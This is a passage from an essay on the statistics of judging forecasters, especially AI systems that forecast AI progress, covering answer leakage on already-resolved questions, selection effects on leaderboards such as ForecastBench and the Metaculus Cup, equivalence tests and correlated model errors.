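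Even a large set of questions can leave small improvements in doubt. On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues broke each question into three to five smaller ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This gap is similar in size to the edge in the running example. The version with smaller questions scored better in 94.4% of resamples, just short of the 95% needed to meet the usual 5% significance level, and the resampling treated all 500 questions as independent.

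Automatic question writing is therefore more useful for extending a forecasting record over time than for adding questions in a single quarter. It could supply questions steadily for years, including relative questions and questions about neglected drivers, which forecasting platforms rarely cover. These questions start without a market price, so the tester also has to provide a baseline.

### Testing on questions already resolved

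A tester could collect years of forecasts in an afternoon by asking an AI model to predict AI progress in every quarter since 2022 as if it did not know the results. These forecasts may be weak evidence of skill because the answers can reach the model in several ways, as Paleka and colleagues show.

A model tested on questions that have already resolved can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that they have resolved. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows the question was scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Similarly, if the question is whether any AI model will reach some score by 2030 and a tester already has the answer in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early,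 and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

Some search engines let later pages through, and a model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt gave a later cutoff, though Paleka and colleagues note that the model could have guessed.

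Questions that a language model writes from old news reports also contain clues to their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news to read. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Leaked answers to a few questions can make an unskilled adviser look skilled. In the running example, the market's average Brier score is 0.17. If an adviser knows the answers to 3.8% of the questions and copies the market price on the rest, the average edge is 0.038 × 0.17, or about 0.0065, which is about two thirds of the skilled adviser's edge.

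A trustworthy test on past questions needs several safeguards:

- People wrote the questions before the outcomes were known, and the tester keeps only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.
- The model searches an archive that someone saved at the time, not today's web.
- The questions opened after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cutoff.
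- The model sees the market price from the forecast date, and the tester scores its edge over that price.

The release-date rule removes most of the extra periods, because a tester can't safely score a model released this quarter on any earlier quarter. Paleka and colleagues also found that companies are training models on data from closer to their release, which leaves a shorter test period for anyone relying on the stated cutoff. A tester could score a 2023 model over the following three years, but the result would apply to a model that few people still use.

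AI progress is an especially difficult subject for these tests because a 2026 model asked to forecast as if it were 2024 may have information about its own capabilities, and so about the benchmark scores it has to forecast.

Saving the evidence at the time partly solves the problem. Bosse and colleagues collected web research on each question in October 2025 and produced the forecasts in a separate step, so Gemini 3 Pro, released near the end of that year, could still answer the questions from research that GPT-5 had gathered weeks earlier. This is valid only if the later model's training data ends before the questions resolve.

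### General forecasting skill

General forecasting tournaments provide far more resolved questions than AI forecasting does. An adviser's record in them could substitute for a record on AI if forecasting skill persists over time and transfers between subjects. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* collects correlations from several studies that are relevant to both conditions.

| Accuracy compared | Correlation |
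|---|---|
| Two random halves of each person's questions, over four seasons | 0.75 |
| Ranks in consecutive seasons, by Brier score | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Ranks in consecutive seasons, by earnings in a prediction market | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Experts' forecasts inside and outside their field, by calibration | 0.39 |
| Experts' forecasts inside and outside their field, by discrimination | 0.31 |
| Short-term and long-term forecasts, by calibration | 0.53 |
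| Short-term and long-term forecasts, by discrimination | 0.44 |

Discrimination is how well a person's forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Skill clearly lasts to some extent. Shared drivers could explain part of the gap between the random halves and the consecutive seasons, because a random split puts questions from the same months into both halves. A lucky view of one year's events would then raise both scores. The studies also used different measures and forecasters, which could explain some of the gap.

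The correlations between fields are weaker. With a correlation of 0.39, an expert who is one standard deviation above average in their own field would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average outside it. These correlations are also based on how people compare with one another, not with a market price.

Psychologists have developed ways to measure skill with fewer questions. Item response models, which they first used for school tests, estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak answers. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted them to forecasts. Their model takes the probability a person gave to what actually happened, transforms it so that it has no upper or lower limit, and treats it as

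transformed forecast = easiness + discrimination × ability + error

The model lets a question's easiness change as its resolution date approaches, so it can compare people who answered different questions at different times. The researchers fitted it to 241 members of the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all of 133 questions.

A tester could use such a model to choose the questions that best separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. But estimating a question's discrimination requires many people to answer it, and many AI progress questions attract few forecasters. The model also assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. If everyone who expected fast progress does well on 20 questions in a fast quarter, the model will give them high ability scores for what may be one lucky bet.

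The Forecasting Proficiency Test takes about an hour and combines reasoning tasks, such as using base rates, with real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top fifth of those tested forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, so the test would miss some excellent forecasters.

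In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, people give five rising values for each quantity. The analyst divides each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values, so that errors on fuel prices and percentages are on the same scale. The data covered 32 questions and 1,194 people. A new AI benchmark has almost no past values from which to calculate that standard deviation. The test was also designed for people, and a language model might do well on the test's reasoning tasks without being a good forecaster.

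Forecasters can also be scored without waiting for outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes comparing people's forecasts with those of their peers, usually an average of the group. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* reports a study of 175 people in which this kind of score had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions and about 0.44 on different ones. The score can help screen out poor forecasters, but it cannot identify people who are more accurate than the crowd, because an adviser who copies the crowd gets a perfect score, while the skilled adviser in the running example loses points for saying 0.80 when the crowd says 0.70.

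The closest evidence on whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts both did substantially better than educated members of the public, but that the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the four AI results. A good general record is a sensible reason to shortlist an adviser, but on this evidence it does not show that they will judge the pace of AI well.

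### Advisers that change every few months

The running example needs more than eight years of questions, but companies replace their AI models within months. A record that long has to pool forecasts from many versions, so it describes a procedure, such as always using a provider's latest model with the same tools and instructions, rather than any single model.

Pooling assumes that the average edge of past versions is a fair guide to the current version's edge, which is doubtful if the versions are improving. Bastani and colleagues estimated that language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench improve by around 0.016 a year, which is more than the edge in the running example. If an adviser improved at that rate against an unchanging baseline, a two-year average would understate the latest version's edge by about 0.016.

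The baseline will probably change as well, since traders can use the same models. The edge could then shrink even while the adviser improves. Each version therefore needs a baseline from its own time. Dominus reports that Good Judgment objected to ForecastBench comparing improving models with two-year-old human forecasts.

A new version can also be worse than the last one. Suppose the versions' true edges average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even if the tester knew the average exactly, there would be a 16% chance that the current version had no edge.

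Testers can reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on the same open questions while the old one remains available. This will quickly expose a serious fault but not a small decline. If the old version gives a correct probability of 0.80 and the new one gives 0.75, the new version loses only 0.0025 per question, and detecting the difference would take about 1,600 independent questions.

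## What can be concluded from a short record, or from the best of many?

Few people who need advice on AI can wait eight years for an adviser to build a record. They usually have a few dozen resolved questions to judge by, and they often compare several advisers and pick the one with the best score. Picking the top scorer makes luck a bigger problem, because that person has probably been lucky, whether or not they are also skilled.

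### The best of many unskilled advisers

Suppose nobody in a group of advisers has an edge over the market. Each answers 40 independent questions of their own, giving each event a probability of 0.80 when the market's probability is 0.70 and the true chance is 0.75. An adviser's average measured edge is zero if 30 of the 40 events happen, and its standard error is about 0.014.

If the averages were exactly normally distributed, the best of 10 such advisers would typically score 1.54 standard errors above zero, and the best of 100 would score 2.51 above. The table uses the exact distribution, which gives slightly lower scores.

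| Advisers, none with an edge | Expected average edge of the best one | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.031 | 99% |

The skilled adviser in the running example has a true edge of only 0.010. After 40 questions, the best of ten unskilled advisers tends to look twice as good as that, and the best of 100 three times as good. Apparent edges due to luck shrink slowly as records get longer. After 396 questions, the best of 100 unskilled advisers still has an average apparent edge of about 0.011.

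The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 advisers, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, and the skilled adviser needs about 1,090 independent questions instead of 396. With ten advisers, the skilled one needs about 750.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the advisers who pass. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. The adviser with the largest p-value that falls below its limit passes, and so does every adviser with a smaller p-value. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* applies the procedure to 33 design features of about 42 forecasting bots. Even if none of the features mattered, an uncorrected 5% test would flag one or two. The article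 also warns that a sample this size can't support many conclusions.

A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the best adviser on one set of questions and then testing that adviser on another, as Metaculus does when it picks its team of bots. Only one adviser takes the second test, so 396 questions are enough again.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford won a forecasting contest with 2,975 participants, after regularly finishing in about the top 20 in earlier years. If all 2,975 were equally skilled, the expected number finishing in the top 20 in both of two given years would be only 0.13. If only 200 of them tried seriously, the expected number would be two, or 0.2 for three years in a row. His earlier placings are therefore stronger evidence of skill than the win.

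### 527 entries against the market price

Developers keep entering new AI systems in ForecastBench, so selection affects its results too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score partly for this reason: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions on 11 August 2026. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval for the entry's edge over the market price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better, though two came close.

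| Entry | Edge over the market | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system of May 2026 | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

A p-value of 0.004 would be convincing in a single test, but the best of 527 entries needs one below about 0.0001 to be significant on its own. Leaving out the entries that clearly lose to the market, those whose intervals fall entirely on the losing side, doesn't change the result, because the limit for the best of the remaining 90 is still about 0.0006. If none of those 90 had an edge, chance alone would put about two of them significantly ahead in an uncorrected test, which is the number Dominus found.

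Dominus argues that these two entries should be read without correction because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the human comparison in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi AI's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to because it was near the top of the same leaderboard. Any luck that put it there is still in its score.

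The comparison also puts the entries at a disadvantage, because ForecastBench scores them against a newer price than the one in their prompts. An entry that copied the price it saw would trail by about 0.008 on average, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched the price they were shown. The results also look more certain than they are, because the resampling treats questions as independent. All 57 of the superforecasters' questions date from one day in July 2024, so one surprise that autumn could have affected several of them.

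### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a four-month tournament on current events, held three times a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, that other AI systems came second and fifth, and that there were hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a Cup has about fifty questions, though Metaculus planned about four new ones a week, or nearly 70 in all.

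The number of entrants makes a tournament look more competitive than it is, because most people answer only a few questions and the scoring rewards being close to the right answer for a long time. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that 1,130 people entered the Spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd, in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those 54.

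Suppose the summer Cup also had 54 serious entrants, all equally skilled. One of them had to win, so the win alone is weak evidence that the winner, a bot called laertes, was better than the rest. The result is stronger evidence about AI systems as a group, but how strong depends on how many of the entrants were bots. Bots would take at least three of the top five places 0.4% of the time if five of the 54 were bots, and 26% of the time if 20 were.

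Hindustan Times also reports that laertes was leading a separate competition for AI systems. That lead is better evidence of its skill, because the win did not depend on the questions in that competition. Jeffrey Liang, who developed laertes, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The newspaper notes that the humans in the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, likens recent tournament results to exhibitions. The newsletter's author works with one of the AI forecasting companies.

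People who describe a record can also select the best questions from it. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic, whose system came second, raised the money within two weeks of the Cup. Its chief executive mentioned that the system had given Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%. He won, so the system's edge on that forecast was 0.13. But if the consensus had been exactly right, the system would still have had a 30% chance of gaining 0.13 and a 70% chance of losing 0.07. One success chosen after the result therefore can't show whether the system's forecast was better than the consensus.

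### How much rankings change as questions resolve

ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding new models to its main leaderboard. According to Dominus, the institute's reason is that agreement between rankings on market questions levels off by then at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But only about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there. Overall agreement can be high even when the top ranks are unstable, because most of the list is weak entries that are easy to tell from the strong ones.

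The preliminary leaderboard ranks models earlier, after at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, which takes about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters. By mid-April only one still did, which Good Judgment called "noise in a small sample". The Forecasting Research Institute considers these early rankings robust, and seventeen entries were above the superforecasters by July. Seventeen entries are harder to attribute to luck than four, but the preliminary leaderboard includes only dataset questions, on which AI systems benefit from processing large amounts of data quickly.

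### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, tested whether the top AI systems differed in accuracy from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None was below 0.05, so the institute called these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

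A p-value above 0.05 means that the data would not be surprising if the two were equally accurate, but they might not be surprising if one was better, either. In the running example, the adviser is better than the market, but over 40 independent questions the adviser passes a 5% test only about 16% of the time. The rest of the time, an analyst who concluded that the two were equally accurate would be wrong.

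The institute qualifies the claim in its title. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its method of comparing them with newer models becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that many confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results could change as more questions resolve.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the institute, mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Its other main objection is that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company had already complained in April that questions averaged about eight forecasters each, when even its smallest projects use at least 16.

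A larger sample would not answer the objection about working conditions, because AI systems might match superforecasters working alone and still lose to a team of them. But a new contest could deal with the problem of the old baseline. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment calls for one in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, and the institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

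Parity with superforecasters is also compatible with Dominus's finding that no entry demonstrably beats the market, because the two tests use different baselines. But people who repeat the parity claim tend to drop its qualifications. In November, for example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup.

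### What an equivalence test requires

To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an analyst has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, which is called the equivalence margin. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests to show that the first forecaster is neither worse nor better than the second by more than the margin. At the 5% level, both tests pass if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

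*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest comparison, Metaculus's professionals led its bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. In the spring they led by 1.25 points, with an equivalent p-value of about 0.49. The summer result looks closer to equality, but its scores were noisier. The published figures imply the intervals below, where a negative number means that the bots led.

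| Season | Professionals' average lead | Standard error | 90% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.8 | −1.8 to 4.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 3.2 | −5.0 to 5.6 |

A five-point gap means that one side gave the actual outcome a probability about 5% higher than the other side did, such as 0.63 instead of 0.60. If the analyst had set that as the margin, the spring comparison would have passed the equivalence test and the summer one would have failed, although the summer gap was smaller and its p-value higher.

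By the same calculation, ForecastBench is far from showing that Cassi AI and the superforecasters are equally good on market questions. Cassi AI's edge over the market was 0.0220 and the superforecasters' was 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. The two answered different questions, so their uncertainties add up, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.016 to 0.025. At the low end, the superforecasters are better by almost their whole measured edge over the market. Showing equivalence within 0.01 would take about 13 times as many market questions from both sides, or about 750 from the superforecasters. Having both answer the same questions could greatly reduce that number, because a paired comparison removes much of the luck.

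Showing that two forecasters are equal to within some margin takes more questions than showing that they differ by that margin. If the adviser and the market in the running example are exactly equal, with a true chance of 0.75, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 and 80% power needs about 640 independent questions. At 40 questions a quarter and a correlation of 0.0625, it needs about 2,200 questions over 55 quarters. Halving the margin quadruples these figures.

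### The probability that an adviser is skilled

Someone choosing an adviser wants to know how likely the adviser is to be skilled, given the record. Bayes' theorem can give that probability, unlike a p-value, but it requires a prior, which here is an estimate of how common skilled advisers are, made before looking at the record.

Suppose 10% of advisers have the edge in the running example, so that events they rate at 0.80 happen 80% of the time. The other 90% have no edge, and events they rate at 0.80 happen 75% of the time. An adviser answers 40 questions and 35 of the events happen, for an average edge of 0.025. This record passes a 5% test if the questions are independent.

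The likelihood ratio compares how probable the record is under the two assumptions:

(0.80 ÷ 0.75)³⁵ × (0.20 ÷ 0.25)⁵ ≈ 3.1

The prior odds that the adviser is skilled are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3.1 gives about 0.35 to 1, a 26% chance that the adviser is skilled. So even after a statistically significant record, the adviser is more likely to be unskilled than skilled.

If the adviser answered all 40 questions in one quarter and the correlation between the questions is 0.0625, they count as about 12 independent ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.4.

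| Share of advisers who are skilled | Probability of skill if the 40 questions are independent | Probability of skill if they count as 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 76% | 58% |

Scaling the evidence this way is an approximation, and it can overstate the case for skill. If the pace has only two states, then in a fast quarter 90% of a skilled adviser's events happen, compared with 85% of an unskilled adviser's. The record of 35 out of 40 is 87.5%, halfway between the two. The likelihood ratio calculated directly from the two-state model is 1.0, which leaves the probability of skill at 10%.

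The conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability of skill, and people can reasonably disagree about it. ForecastBench suggests a low prior for AI systems tested against a market, because only 90 of the 527 entries avoided a significant loss. With a prior of 10%, it would take about 630 independent questions on average to raise the probability of skill to 90%.

This approach also accounts for selection. If the prior is right, the 26% applies to any adviser with that record, including one the reader picked from a list of 100. If few advisers on the list are skilled, the prior is already low.

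### When the better-looking adviser is a sensible choice

A significance test makes sense for a reader who has a good default, such as the market price, and needs a reason to abandon it, but someone who has to hire one of two advisers at the same fee has no default. If one adviser is better by 0.01 per question, as in the running example, that adviser will be ahead after 40 independent questions 73% of the time and tied 11% of the time. Picking whoever is ahead, and tossing a coin if they are tied, therefore finds the better adviser 79% of the time. Waiting for a significant result would usually take years, and the reader would have to choose on other grounds in the meantime.

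If the difference in skill is too small to show up, choosing the wrong forecaster may also cost little, unless the decision is expensive. Suppose a foundation is considering a $100 million programme that will be worth $133 million if AI progress is fast and nothing otherwise. The programme breaks even if the chance of fast progress is 75%. The market says 70% and the adviser says 80%. If the adviser is right, the programme gains about $7 million on average, and if the market is right, it loses about $7 million. Even if the adviser is right, their Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, which a record of 40 questions would usually fail to detect.

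The record helps even less if its questions also depended on the pace of progress. With 40 questions in a single quarter and a correlation of 0.0625, the better adviser comes out ahead only about 60% of the time: almost always in a fast quarter, but about a fifth of the time in a slow one. An adviser who expects fast progress may have won on all those questions because of one correct guess about the pace, and the foundation would be staking $100 million on the same guess. The foundation should look for a record that covers both fast and slow quarters, and should test it by quarter instead of by question.

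The investors who put $25 million into Mantic may have seen evidence beyond one tournament, since the company also tests its system on historical data. They can also spread their money over many companies, so one mistake costs them only that stake. But CNA reports that some companies and government agencies already use Mantic's system. An agency that relied on a single adviser for all its plans about AI could not spread its risk as investors can.

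### Why a panel of AI models adds less than it seems to

Acting only when several AI models agree may protect a cautious reader less than waiting for several people to agree, because the models' errors are more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

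By the formula for the effective number of questions, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models at the same correlation can never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1 independent people, and a large crowd counts as at most five.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If an event with an 80% chance fails to happen, every good forecaster has a large error in the same direction. The Metaculus community had an average Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so such luck can explain at most about half of the models' error variance of about 0.16. Removing that much luck leaves a correlation of about 0.5, and three models would then count as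 about 1.5 independent ones.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but when Spiro excluded the 27% of questions that looked most suspicious, the correlation barely changed. The models are now old and did not search for news, so newer systems with different tools may have less in common.

Adding weak models can make a panel worse. Wilson reports that a team of Metaculus's ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points in summer 2026, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

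Forecasters in the baseline crowd may consult the same models. Spiro checked whether Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, beyond what the eventual outcomes would explain. The estimated effect was small and not significant (p = 0.36), but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro concludes that the data can't rule out a meaningful influence.
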